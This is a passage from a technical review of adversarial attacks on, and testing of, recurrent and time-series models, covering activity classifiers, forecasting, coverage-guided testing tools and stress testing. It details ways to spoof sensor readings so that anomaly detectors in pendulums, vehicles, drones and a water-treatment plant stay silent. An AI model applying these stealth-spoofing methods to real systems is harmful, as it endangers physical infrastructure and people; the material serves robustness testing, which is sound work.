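A later test used smartphone recordings of six activities, including standing and walking downstairs. Another GRU, with 50 numbers in its state, took nine accelerometer and gyroscope signals as input and reached 93.41% accuracy. Deka and colleagues attacked it with the construction from their existence proof, refining the perturbation several times at each step. They drew 300 test windows that the network had classified correctly and tried to make it label each activity as each of the others. The table gives the success rates in per cent, and its last column counts any wrong label as a success.

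| Actual activity | Walking | Upstairs | Downstairs | Sitting | Standing | Lying | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | – | 55 | 44 | 18 | 21 | 0 | 89 |
| Upstairs | 46 | – | 31 | 27 | 4 | 6 | 85 |
| Downstairs | 50 | 86 | – | 6 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| Sitting | 11 | 11 | 7 | – | 98 | 0 | 100 |
| Standing | 77 | 23 | 30 | 100 | – | 0 | 100 |
| Lying | 0 | 13 | 0 | 16 | 0 | – | 21 |

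The pattern of the errors is more useful to a tester than the high rates. The attack almost always makes the network label sitting as standing and standing as sitting. The network already labelled 18.5% of unaltered sitting windows as standing, so the attack enlarged a weakness that ordinary testing would also reveal. Lying down is hard to imitate or disguise, probably because it turns the phone and shifts gravity to another axis. The attack turns standing into walking in 77% of cases but walking into standing in only 21%, presumably because adding a ripple to a still signal takes less change than cancelling the swings of a step. If so, false reports of walking are a candidate failure mode, which the tester could check by shaking the phone of someone standing still.

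### One reading in many windows

In these tests, the network read each signal once, from beginning to end. Software that uses sliding windows usually resets the network's hidden state for every window. The same reading then appears near the end of one window and earlier in the next, with a different hidden state each time. An attack may raise the reading in one window and lower it in the other, even though the sensor delivers only one value for both.

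Take five readings, v1 to v5, and three windows of three readings each. Suppose that the loss in each window has these gradients:

| Reading | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
| v2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | – | −0.2 |
| v3 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| v4 | – | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| v5 | – | – | −0.3 | −0.3 |

FGSM, applied window by window, raises v3 in windows 1 and 3 but lowers it in window 2. It also makes conflicting changes to v2. No recorded signal could contain all of these changes.

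Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require each reading to be changed by the same amount in every window that contains it. Their method adds the gradients from those windows, as in the last column, and moves the reading in the direction of the sum. In this example it lowers v3, which helps the attack on window 2 and hinders it on the other two. To a first approximation, the contradictory changes would raise the total loss by 3.1ε and the shared changes by 1.5ε. The full method repeats the calculation ten times, adds each round's rescaled gradient to a running total that sets the direction, and limits every change to 10% of the reading's value. Fink and colleagues imposed the same consistency on their sixteen neighbouring windows at CERN.

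Su and colleagues attacked four forecasting models that read 96 values and predict the next 96, so most readings belong to 96 windows. The older attacks could change the same reading differently in different windows, so the team picked one of those changes at random for each reading. Averaged over the four models, their own method raised the mean squared error by 10.9% on data from electricity transformers, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. The best older attack raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%. On SegRNN, the only recurrent model of the four, the new method raised the error by 10.6%, 14.8% and 4.0%, while five of the eight older attacks lowered it on the traffic data. Picking at random is a weak way to reconcile the changes, and using the most common direction across windows would have made the older attacks harder to beat.

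The consistent perturbation does less damage than the older attacks do when they can give the same reading different values in different windows. On traffic data, against a convolutional model called TimesNet, FGSM raised the error by 85.9% under this looser rule, and most of the other older attacks raised it by between 60% and 105%. The consistent perturbation raised it by 15.5%. For this model, a tester who used FGSM on each window separately would overstate the damage more than fivefold, because most of it comes from signals that could not exist.

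The method of Su and colleagues still needs future readings. The sum for each reading includes windows that end as many as 95 readings later, and the loss in each window compares the forecast with the 96 values after it. An attack on a running system would have to choose the change when only the first of those windows was complete. Consistent perturbations therefore suit tests on recordings, where they prevent a reading from having different values in different windows. Whether a physical disturbance could produce them is a separate question.

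### Choosing the moment

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, restrict the attack to a rolling buffer of recent readings and focus on when to attack. Their target is a convolutional network that forecasts a household's power use one minute ahead. With each forecast, the system outputs an interval that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. The attack alters the input only when this interval is among the widest tenth or so of recent intervals, using FGSM, BIM or a version of BIM with momentum.

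Tests of INTARG used about two million readings from one household and records from 25 houses in Austin, Texas, and compared it with an attack without selective timing. With BIM and ε = 0.05, on data scaled from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error for the single household was 0.280 under INTARG and 0.129 under the other attack. For the Austin houses, it was 0.241 and 0.100. INTARG produced the higher error in every setting tested, up to 2.42 times as high. A detector of altered inputs also performed worse against INTARG.

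These factors compare the errors from two attacks at the attacked moments only, so they do not measure how much harm the attack adds. A wide interval normally means low confidence. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe it as a sign of high confidence, though they also note that the intervals widen when demand is volatile. INTARG thus picks moments when the model is least certain, many of them at peaks in demand, and the forecast may be poor at those moments even without an attack. To measure the harm the attack adds, a tester would run the unaltered readings through the model at the same moments and subtract that error.

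Two missing details also leave it unclear whether the attack could run live. Computing the gradient of a forecasting loss usually requires the true next value, which nobody has yet, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues do not say what they use instead. They also do not say whether a reading altered for one forecast stays altered in later windows. If it reverts, the same reading has different values in different windows, which is the contradiction Su and colleagues set out to remove.

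### Generators trained in advance

GENADA moved the heavy computation to a training phase but still needed a complete window. In *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) trained generators that need only present and past information. They attacked a closed loop, in which the controller's output affects what the sensors measure next. The target was an extended Kalman filter rather than a neural network. This standard algorithm carries forward an estimate of a machine's physical state and corrects it with each measurement. An anomaly detector compares every measurement with the filter's prediction and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

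The attack must keep the probability of an alarm at any step within the normal false-alarm rate, which is 1% for the pendulum, but it has no norm budget. A case with linear dynamics shows how an attack can do great damage within this limit. The attacker replaces each measurement with the filter's prediction plus a little noise. The detector detects nothing unusual, while the controller no longer receives any information about the machine. An unstable machine, such as a pendulum balanced upright, then drifts further and further from the estimate. The difference between the true and false measurements grows with the drift, so a test with a small fixed norm budget would exclude this attack.

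For nonlinear machines, Khazraei and colleagues train a network to produce the false measurements. The training cost at each step is

cost(t) = g(t) − c · ‖y(t) − ŷ(t)‖

where g(t) is the detector's signal, y(t) is the true measurement, ŷ(t) is the measurement that the filter's estimate implies, and c sets the balance between stealth and damage. One generator, a feed-forward network, receives the current measurement and the filter's previous estimate. The other is recurrent, receives only the measurement, and has to build its own substitute for the estimate in its hidden state. Both train on many simulated runs and then work in real time.

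On a simulated pendulum, the attacks' success depended heavily on how much training the generators had. Generators trained over 50 time steps never succeeded. After 100 steps, the feed-forward generator tipped the pendulum to 22.5° undetected in all 100 trials and the recurrent one did so in 81, but neither reached 60°. After 170 steps, both reached every angle up to 180° in every trial. An older method, based on a linear approximation around the upright position, reached 22.5° in every trial, 45° in only 14%, and 60° in none. The recurrent generator also needed more simulated runs. When trained on ten runs of 150 steps, it reached 22.5° in 4% of trials, while the feed-forward one did so in 100%. With 100 runs, the recurrent generator's success rate rose to 96%. A tester who stopped early or relied on the linear method could have concluded that the pendulum was safe.

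Khazraei and colleagues applied the same designs to self-driving vehicles and drones. With long enough training, the feed-forward generator did slightly better on average. In CARLA, a city-driving simulator, generators trained on a simple path remained effective on more complex routes, and the attack still worked when the sensors' reporting rate changed. A single generator that works on many routes is better evidence of a common weakness than a separate perturbation for each route.

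According to the theory for linear systems with a Kalman filter, an undetected attack can cause unlimited error only if the system has an unstable motion and the attacker controls every sensor that responds to it. Engineers can therefore prevent unlimited undetected error by protecting at least one responding sensor for each unstable motion.

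## Searching for failures by coverage and by trial

Suppose an activity classifier confuses slow walking with standing and also mislabels stair climbing when the phone slips in its belt. A tester who collected five hundred failing windows from slow walkers would learn nothing about the failure caused by the slipping phone.

Attacks that maximise the loss are not designed to find different faults. From a given window, FGSM always produces the same perturbation. PGD can start from different random points, but it climbs the same loss surface each time and often produces similar perturbations. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured this clustering on an LSTM that reads images of handwritten digits row by row. They collected equal numbers of failing inputs from gradient attacks and from their tool, testRNN, and computed the average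 cosine of the angle between pairs of perturbations of the same image. The cosine is 1 for perturbations in the same direction and 0 for perturbations at right angles. On one image, the average was 0.60 for the attacks and 0.28 for testRNN. On another, it was 0.56 for the attacks and 0.29 for testRNN.

The comparison favours testRNN, which adds random noise to images, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The figures support the claim that gradient attacks return clustered failures, but they don't show that testRNN's failures have different causes.

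### Keeping the inputs that reach something new

Programmers use code coverage, a record of which lines their tests have run, to spread their tests across a program, since a line that has never run may hide a fault. In a neural network almost every input runs the same code, so researchers instead measure coverage as the share of the model's internal states or transitions that a set of tests has exercised. A hidden state can take almost any value in its range, so the tester must first group similar values into abstract states.

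In the earlier example with three readings, the state is a single number between −1 and 1, so a tester could divide its range into ten intervals of 0.2. The table lists the inputs in the order they are run and, for each one, the intervals that no earlier input reached.

| Readings | States | New intervals | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, −0.10, −0.10 | 0.291, 0.161, 0.045 | 0 to 0.2; 0.2 to 0.4 | positive |
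| 0.25, −0.15, −0.15 | 0.245, 0.070, −0.087 | −0.2 to 0 | negative |
| 3.00, −0.10, −0.10 | 0.995, 0.662, 0.458 | 0.4 to 0.6; 0.6 to 0.8; 0.8 to 1 | positive |

A coverage-guided search alters an input at random, runs the model on it, and checks whether the answer is wrong. It also keeps altered inputs that reach a new abstract state or make a new transition, and alters those further. In the example, the knock to the sensor adds three new intervals without changing the answer, while the input that flips the answer adds only one. A loss-maximising attack would discard the knock as a failed attempt, but a coverage-guided search keeps it and tries variations of it.

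### DeepCruiser and testRNN

Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) applied this method in *DeepCruiser* to DeepSpeech, a Mozilla speech recogniser whose LSTM has a state of 2,048 numbers. They ran a fifth of the training recordings through the network and saved every state. They reduced each state to three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They then divided each of the three axes into equal intervals, which made a grid of boxes, and treated each box as one abstract state. The saved states fell into 553 of the 1,000 boxes with 10 intervals per axis, and into 263,106 of the million boxes with 100.

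An abstract transition links two boxes if the network moved from one to the other in a single step. Du and colleagues also recorded how often each transition followed each kind of input, and defined five criteria on the result:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Basic state coverage | Share of the boxes visited in training that the tests also visit |
| k-step state boundary coverage | Share of the boxes up to k steps outside the training region that the tests visit |
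| Basic transition coverage | Share of the transitions seen in training that the tests repeat |
| Input space coverage | Kinds of input that the tests supply at each box, relative to those seen there in training |
| Weighted input coverage | The same, weighted by the probability of the transitions that follow |

Boundary coverage is the only criterion that counts states never reached in training. The experiments used only basic state coverage, which counts the states reached in training that tests visit again.

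The search started from 100 recordings and added noise or changed the volume, pitch or speed, within limits meant to keep the words equally clear to a listener. A changed recording counted as a failure if its transcript contained too many word errors. If it didn't fail but reached a new box, the search queued it for further changes. In 12 hours, coverage rose from 26.1% to 43.2% on the coarsest grid and from 5.5% to 28.4% on the finest. The starting figures differ even though the recordings were the same, so a coverage figure means little without the grid settings.

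To link coverage to errors, Du and colleagues made 10,000 altered versions of recordings that the network had transcribed perfectly. Versions with more word errors shared fewer boxes with their originals. They call this correlation strong but show it only in a plot. However, a network that outputs different words will usually have passed through different states, so this pattern would appear even if searching for new states did not help find errors. They did not report a comparison with the same search without coverage guidance, which would have tested whether the guidance helps.

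The criteria in testRNN describe what an LSTM's memory does over time. Boundary coverage checks, at each step, whether some test has brought the average value of the forget gate close to the highest value seen in training. Step-wise coverage checks whether some test has made the hidden state change sharply at that step:

Δ(t) = |P(t) − P(t−1)| + |N(t) − N(t−1)|

P(t) is the sum of the positive numbers in the hidden state, and N(t) is the sum of the negative ones. Temporal coverage tracks the size of P(t) + N(t) over a stretch of the sequence. It averages the values within five segments and labels each segment low, middle or high, which gives 3⁵, or 243, possible patterns. The sums lose a lot of detail. For example, the states (0.5, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.5) have the same P and N, but the rest of the network may treat them differently.

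The tool first alters inputs at random. When coverage stops rising, it switches to a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly takes the test closest to meeting an unmet condition, makes altered copies, and keeps the best of them. An earlier version of the tool, described in *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), deliberately did not aim tests at the coverage criteria, to prevent the search from raising the score without improving the testing. The later version does aim tests at the criteria, so it lacks this safeguard.

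An altered image counts as a failure if it stays within a set distance of the original and the model gives it a different label. For film reviews, the tool replaces words with synonyms or inserts, swaps and deletes words. The altered reviews are easier to read than those from a gradient attack, but the tool still treats the original label as correct, even though deleting "not" from a review can reverse its meaning.

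Huang and colleagues also counted how often the tests met each condition, which shows where in a sequence the network reacts. On the digits, the hidden state changed sharply in the middle rows and hardly at all near the bottom. They conclude that the top half of an image is usually enough to classify it. Such a network might confuse digits that differ mainly in their lower half, which a tester could check with ordinary images.

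### RNN-Test

Neither tool uses gradients to raise coverage. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, combine the two ideas in one objective and change the input in the direction that increases it:

objective = Σ over layers [h(t−1) + c(t) − h(t)] + Σ e(k)

The vectors h and c are the hidden state and the cell state of an LSTM, and the objective adds up their entries. The step t is usually a single step chosen at random. The first sum grows when the previous hidden state and the current cell state rise while the current hidden state falls. Guo and colleagues reason that the current hidden state normally rises with the other two, so making it fall while they rise should make the network behave abnormally. In an LSTM, h(t) is the output gate multiplied by tanh(c(t)). If c(t) is positive and rising, h(t) can fall only if the output gate closes, so the attack works partly by reducing how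 much of the cell state passes into the hidden state.

The reasoning is weaker for h(t−1). In a network with a recurrent weight of −0.9, as in the earlier example, it is normal for the next state to fall whenever the previous one rises. The objective still has the practical advantage of requiring no correct label, so it can test models that output text or other sequences, for which a wrong answer is harder to define.

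The second sum adds up states e(k) that the tests have not yet covered but are close to covering. Guo and colleagues define two kinds of coverage. In hidden state coverage, a number in the hidden state counts as covered once it has been the largest in its vector, so a vector of 200 numbers needs at least 200 inputs for full coverage at any one step. Cell state coverage divides the range of tanh(c) into five sections and measures how much of the cell state falls into each, focusing on the rarely visited sections at the ends.

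These measures replace neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output has exceeded a threshold at least once. Guo and colleagues tested a small language model with two layers and ten time steps. They treated the LSTM cell at each layer and step as one unit, which gave only 20 units. Neuron coverage reached 100% after at most four inputs, even with a threshold of 0.5, and a search guided by neuron coverage alone found no adversarial inputs.

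The main experiments compared RNN-Test with random changes, an FGSM-based attack, and a version of DLFuzz, which combines a gradient attack with neuron coverage. For the language model, the table gives perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the text. For the spell checker and the speech recogniser, it gives the share of altered inputs that worsened the output.

| Method | Language model, perplexity | Spell checker | Speech recogniser |
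|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered input | 150.5 | – | – |
| Random changes | 230.0 | 64.6% | 40.7% |
| FGSM-based | 240.1 | 73.6% | 90.0% |
| DLFuzz-based | 233.4 | 73.6% | 67.5% |
| RNN-Test, hidden state coverage | 285.1 | 73.6% | 100% |
| RNN-Test, cell state coverage | 277.4 | 76.4% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage alone | 150.5 | 73.6% | 10.0% |
| Hidden state coverage alone | 238.1 | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Cell state coverage alone | 237.0 | 77.8% | 55.0% |

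RNN-Test has a clear lead on the language model. Its lead over FGSM on the speech recogniser is less certain, because the test set had only 20 recordings and ten percentage points is just two recordings. Coverage without the first sum gave mixed results. Cell state coverage alone had the highest success rate on the spell checker, but hidden state coverage alone did no better than random noise on the speech recogniser.

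Guo and colleagues also report a large advantage over testRNN on handwritten digits. Out of 500 images, RNN-Test found failing versions of 348 with hidden state coverage and 279 with cell state coverage. testRNN found 63 failures in 2,000 tests with targeted changes and 26 with random ones. However, Guo and colleagues took the testRNN figures from the testRNN paper, which used a different network. RNN-Test also follows gradients and moves on to the next image after one success, whereas testRNN keeps altering the same images whether or not they fail. The comparison shows that gradients find failures efficiently, as expected, but it is weak evidence about which tool finds more kinds of failure.

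### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Criticism of coverage began with studies of neuron-based criteria, which *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) summarises. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that neuron coverage was not strongly or positively correlated with defect detection. Li and colleagues found that the criteria did not distinguish well between test sets of equal size that contained different shares of misclassified natural inputs. Dong and colleagues found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness.

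Huang and colleagues defend coverage by arguing that a criterion need not correlate with adversarial inputs, because its purpose is to spread natural-looking tests over many kinds of behaviour. Guo and colleagues concede that, on their three models, coverage had a weakly positive or even negative correlation with the damage done, and that most methods reached similar coverage regardless of how successful they were. They still recommend coverage for guiding the search, because the perturbations it produced differed from those of the other methods when plotted in two dimensions.

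Xie and colleagues accept the criticism of older criteria and propose their own. They trace which neurons contribute most to each decision and count how many distinct paths of such neurons the tests exercise. In their experiments, this measure did distinguish test sets with different numbers of natural errors. They did not design or test it for recurrent networks, where a path would also have to span time steps.

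The best evidence for recurrent networks is Huang and colleagues' comparison of random and targeted changes, because the two searches ran the same number of tests and differed mainly in how strongly they were directed toward increasing coverage. Each started from 200 original inputs, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | Search | Tests | Failing inputs | Originals with a failure | Step-wise coverage | Temporal coverage |
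|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | random | 10,000 | 226 | 18 | 52% | 66% |
| Digits | targeted | 10,000 | 244 | 32 | 100% | 79% |
| Film reviews | random | 10,000 | 308 | 88 | 40% | 77% |
| Film reviews | targeted | 10,000 | 367 | 97 | 58% | 82% |
| Molecules | random | 2,000 | 812 | 190 | 100% | 91% |
| Molecules | targeted | 2,000 | 834 | 194 | 100% | 95% |
| Video | random | 10,000 | 3,613 | 112 | 90% | 31% |
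| Video | targeted | 10,000 | 4,201 | 156 | 100% | 66% |

On the digits, step-wise coverage nearly doubled, but the number of failing inputs rose by only 8%. In a longer run of 100,000 tests, targeted changes raised all three kinds of coverage to 100%, from between 57% and 70%, but the number of failures rose by only about 3%, from 1,778 to 1,830.

The failures did become more varied in that they came from more originals, 32 instead of 18 on the digits and 156 instead of 112 on the videos. This supports the argument that coverage spreads the search, but two originals can fail for the same reason. Nobody sorted the failures by cause, which would have tested the argument directly.

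Another experiment shows that criteria based on change over time are sensitive to variety in the inputs. When Huang and colleagues derived 5,000 tests from images of a single digit, temporal coverage reached 38%, compared with 79% for tests from all ten digits. Neuron coverage was already 93% with one digit. A tester could have found the missing digits by checking the labels, so coverage is most useful for differences that labels don't record, such as the position of the phone or the rhythm of a step.

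Huang and colleagues demonstrated one such hidden difference by planting a backdoor, a fault that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a small pattern appears in the image. For one class of digits, images with the pattern raised step-wise coverage from 18% to 25%, while clean test images left it unchanged. The pattern had no such effect in a network without the backdoor. This shows that coverage can register the fault, but not that a search would have found it, because the experimenters already had images with the pattern.

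Huang and colleagues also cite a study of non-recurrent networks by Yan and colleagues. Training those networks on failures found by one method, either coverage-guided testing or PGD, did not necessarily protect them against the other. The two methods seem to find partly different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both. None of these results justifies treating a high coverage score as evidence that few failures remain.

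### Starting from errors on real data

A tester can also start with the errors a model makes on unaltered data. *TSFool*, by Wang, Du and colleagues, uses a simplified copy of the network to choose which of these errors to study. The copy is a weighted automaton, a machine with a small number of states that moves between them with certain probabilities. Ma and colleagues had used a similar copy to search for errors on the driving data.

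The automaton's states are groups of the network's hidden states. Wang and colleagues divide the range of possible readings into narrow intervals and build one matrix of transition probabilities for each interval. To process a window, the automaton multiplies its vector of state probabilities by the matrix for each reading in turn, and a last matrix converts the result into probabilities for the classes:

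p = I · E(1) · E(2) · … · E(T) · O

I is the starting vector, E(t) is the matrix for the interval that contains reading t, and O is the output matrix. For example, suppose an automaton has the states "still" and "moving" and starts in "still". A large reading moves it from "still" to "moving" with probability 0.7 and keeps it in "moving" with probability 0.9. The probability of "moving" is 0.7 after one large reading and 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.84, after two. If the output matrix gives walking a probability of 0.9 in "moving" and 0.1 in "still", the probability of walking after two large readings is about 0.77.

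TSFool looks for series that the automaton classifies correctly and the network does not. The automaton groups readings by their values, so Wang and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign that the series looks typical of its class but the network represents it wrongly. For each one, TSFool finds the most similar series of the same class that the network classifies correctly. It moves from that series towards the misclassified one until it reaches the point where the label changes, then adds a little noise to cross it. The result lies between two real recordings of the same activity, which makes it more plausible than a perturbation that follows the gradient alone.

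Wang and colleagues tested TSFool on recurrent classifiers for ten UCR datasets. It succeeded on 87.8% of attempts, compared with 76.8% for PGD and 72.1% for FGSM. Its average change was 4.6% of the input range, compared with 22.7% for PGD and 37.1% for FGSM. Two black-box attacks made smaller changes but took 9 to 12 seconds per series, compared with 0.02 seconds for TSFool. FGSM, which uses gradients, was the fastest method at 0.002 seconds, although Wang and colleagues argue that TSFool is needed partly because gradients take a lot of computation to obtain from recurrent networks.

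The success rates are for somewhat different tasks, because TSFool chooses series close to known errors while the other attacks had to alter every test series. Wang and colleagues say that a further comparison on the same series supports their result. For a tester, the choice of series matters more than the success rate. TSFool can show how far a known error extends into the surrounding data, which helps show whether the error is isolated or part of a failure mode. It can't find a fault in a region where the network has made no errors yet, so the test data must already include some difficult cases.

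### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures in a simulator and prefers those that ordinary disturbances could cause. The simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings, for instance a self-driving car and a pedestrian. At each step, a second program chooses the disturbances, such as the pedestrian's next movement and the errors in the car's measurements. Its task is to find the most probable sequence that ends in a failure:

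maximise Σ log p(d(t) | s(t)) subject to a failure within T steps

Here d(t) is the disturbance at step t, s(t) is the state of the simulation, and p is the probability of that disturbance according to a model the tester supplies. Adding the logarithms of the steps' probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

The program uses reinforcement learning, trying many sequences and adjusting its choices according to a score. It loses points for each improbable disturbance and many more if the run ends without a failure. That second penalty can grow with the distance by which the car missed the pedestrian, so the program can improve long before it causes its first collision. The method requires no gradients from the simulator or the car's software.

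Suppose a collision occurs once the measurement errors add up to four standard deviations, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. A single error of that size lowers the log-probability by 4²/2, or 8. Four errors of one standard deviation together lower it by only 4 × 1/2, or 2, so the sequence with four small errors is about 400 times as likely as the one with a single large error. With errors of this kind, the most likely failure also has the smallest L2 norm, so the search solves the smallest-change problem from the first section. The two problems differ when some disturbances are more common than others, or when one error makes the next more likely.

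*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses a recurrent network to search for failures. An earlier version used a network without memory, which had to read the simulator's internal state at each step and required a separate search for every starting situation. The recurrent network keeps the history of the run in its hidden state and receives the starting situation as an input, so one trained network can search across a continuous range of starting positions and speeds. The paper demonstrates this with a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing.

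Starting the search from different points can also expose different faults. From a fixed start, a search for the single most likely failure tends to return the same collision repeatedly, much as PGD does. Khazraei and colleagues also trained recurrent generators in simulation, but they rewarded disturbances for evading an alarm, so training did not favor disturbances that occur naturally.

Reinforcement learning may settle on a failure that is not the most likely one, or find none where one exists. The ranking also depends on the tester's model of the disturbances. For example, a wet sensor would produce the same measurement error for several seconds. If the model treats errors as independent, it assigns such a run far too low a probability, and the search will avoid the failures that rain would cause.

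## Which changes a sensor signal can undergo

The result of any attack depends on which changes to the signal the tester allows. Limits that are too loose let the search return failures on signals that no sensor could produce, while limits that are too tight exclude common disturbances, such as those caused by a loose strap.

### Why image budgets fit sensors badly

Norm budgets became standard in image recognition, where all pixels share one scale, usually 0 to 255, and a small budget allows only changes that a person would not notice. Sensor data have no common scale. Sensors in a chemical plant measure temperatures, pressures and flows in different units and with different amounts of noise, and people rarely inspect individual readings.

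A norm budget also does not account for how the sensor moves. Tilting a phone by 10 degrees shifts part of gravity onto another axis and can change the reading there by 0.17 g. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 g excludes this change, although phones often slip in their belts. The same budget allows the signal to jump up and down by 0.1 g at every reading, 50 times a second, which rarely happens when a person walks.

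*On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms* (Yan, Yang and Qiu, 2021) lists noise, mixed sensor types and dependence between sensors as features that distinguish machine data from images, but its attack makes little use of them. The attack is BIM, a method from image recognition, with the 0 to 255 limit on pixel values removed and no limits on sensor values added. It targets a fault detector for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 variables that researchers often use as a test case. The detector uses an LSTM to predict the next measurements from the last 120 and raises an alarm if the prediction errors are unusual.

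Yan and colleagues measured the probability that the detector scores a faulty sample as more anomalous than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.937 on unaltered data, 0.884 with a budget of 0.00025 on normalised readings, and 0.621 with a budget of 0.035. The 0.00025 budget may be finer than a real instrument can register. A 12-bit converter divides its range into 4,096 steps, so if the normalised readings span four units, each step is about 0.001. Rounding would then leave roughly three in four readings unchanged and move the rest by a full step.

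### From physical limits to constraints

Accelerometers typically have ranges from ±2 g to ±16 g, and gyroscopes from ±250 to ±2,000 degrees per second, according to *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed. A search can enforce the sensor's range by projection, clipping any out-of-range reading to the nearest limit after each step, just as PGD clips changes larger than ε. Rounding to the instrument's resolution is also a projection, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the tester usually rounds the finished signal and runs the model on it again.

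A mask limits the number of channels affected. It multiplies the perturbation by 1 for each channel that the disturbance can reach and by 0 for the others, which keep their true values. Smoothness often enters as a penalty on the difference between neighbouring changes:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − c · Σ (δ(t) − δ(t−1))²

A larger c makes the perturbation smoother and the attack weaker. The tester can also set a hard limit on the difference between neighbouring changes.

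This example uses three accelerometer readings and one gyroscope reading, all in scaled units, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. In this example, the gradients of the loss are 4, −1 and 3 for the accelerometer readings and 2 for the gyroscope reading. The third accelerometer reading is 1.96, and the sensor's range ends at 2.00. The table adds one limit at a time and shows the most damaging changes still allowed.

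| Limit added | Accelerometer changes | Gyroscope change | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm budget only | +0.10, −0.10, +0.10 | +0.10 | 1.00 |
| Mask on the gyroscope | +0.10, −0.10, +0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Measurement range | +0.10, −0.10, +0.04 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Neighbouring changes differ by at most 0.05 | +0.10, +0.05, +0.04 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Resolution of 0.02 | +0.10, +0.06, +0.04 | 0 | 0.46 |

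Together, the limits remove more than half of the predicted damage. The smoothness limit reverses the second change, which then slightly weakens the attack.

Filtering and normalisation act after the disturbance has entered the signal, so the tester includes them in the function f and computes the gradient through them. A moving average over three readings shrinks the changes +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 to about 0.03 but leaves a steady change of 0.1 unchanged. Normalisation that subtracts the window's mean removes the steady change. In a system that does both, a harmful disturbance must vary slowly enough to pass the filter but still vary within the window.

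Signals from sensors on the same body must also be consistent with each other. Turning a phone produces a gyroscope signal and changes how gravity is split across the accelerometer's axes, so if an attack alters only the gyroscope signal, the data will indicate a rotation that did not happen. A tester can keep the signals consistent by searching over underlying disturbances and calculating the effect of each on every channel.

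### Budgets from measured noise

The CERN study built its perturbations in this way. Fink and colleagues examined the noise in normal recordings from the two beam-loss monitors and distinguished two sources. Electronic noise affects each monitor separately, while fluctuations in the beam affect both at once. The perturbation of monitor c at time t is therefore the sum of a shared part and a separate part:

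δ(t, c) = σ(c) · [0.10 · u(t) + 0.02 · v(t, c)]

Here σ(c) is the standard deviation of that monitor's signal in the window, and the attack chooses u and v between −1 and 1. Without scaling by σ(c), a budget that suits the stronger signal would swamp the weaker one. Fink and colleagues describe 0.10 and 0.02 as a conservative upper bound on plausible fluctuations.

Suppose that at one moment the loss rises by 3 per standard deviation of the first monitor and falls by 1 per standard deviation of the second. If each monitor could change freely by 0.12 standard deviations, the attack would raise the first and lower the second, increasing the loss by 0.48. Under the formula, the shared part has to raise both monitors, which increases the loss by 0.10 × (3 − 1) = 0.20. The separate parts add 0.02 × (3 + 1) = 0.08, for a total of 0.28.

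In the tests, the label stayed the same on 79.4% of the windows with the structured perturbation, compared with 66.9% when every reading had the same limit of 0.12 and there was no shared part.

Fink and colleagues placed a small layer in front of the network to handle the preprocessing. The layer adds the perturbation to the raw signal, recomputes the mean and standard deviation, and keeps the padding at zero. Standard attack software can then search over u and v without modification.

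They also tested attacks that ignore parts of this preprocessing. One version used the mean and standard deviation of the unaltered window, and another could change the padding. They then checked each apparent failure in the real software. The figures below come from one of the two attack libraries they used.

| Attack | Label held, according to the attack | Label held in the real software |
|---|---|---|
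| Full preprocessing | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Mean and standard deviation fixed | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Padding open to change | 71.6% | 91.9% |

The simplified attacks reported too many failures and found fewer real ones than the full attack, because they made changes that the software would undo. The results also depended on the library; the other one gave 79.4% for the full attack with the same settings.

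The results depend heavily on the noise estimate. Halving both budgets raised the share of stable labels from 79.4% to 87.2%, and doubling them lowered it to 39.2%. If the engineers had underestimated the noise by a factor of two, they would have missed failures on about 40% of the windows.

The attack over sixteen successive windows from the first section used the same budget. The class scores changed gradually from one window to the next, as Fink and colleagues wanted, although their search did not require it. The curve for "channeling" shrank but kept its general shape, so an operator could not count on a jagged curve as a warning. The network is convolutional and averages its features over the whole window, which may explain why the error persisted as the window moved. A recurrent network that depends more on its latest readings might react differently.

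### When only some sensors can change

A water-treatment plant has many sensors, and a disturbance may reach only a few of them. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2020) examines how many sensors an adversary would have to control. It uses records from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working purification plant in Singapore that researchers use as a testbed. The records cover seven days of normal operation, followed by four days in which the operators carried out 36 attacks, such as making tanks overflow.

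The detector was an LSTM that predicted the plant's next state and raised an alarm when any signal's prediction errors, summed over ten steps, exceeded a threshold. The adversary had to prevent an alarm during one of the recorded attacks by altering the readings of a few sensors, each by any amount. The budget was therefore the number of signals altered, a form of the L0 norm. Zizzo and colleagues counted each of two pairs of consecutive attacks as one, which left 34 recorded attacks.

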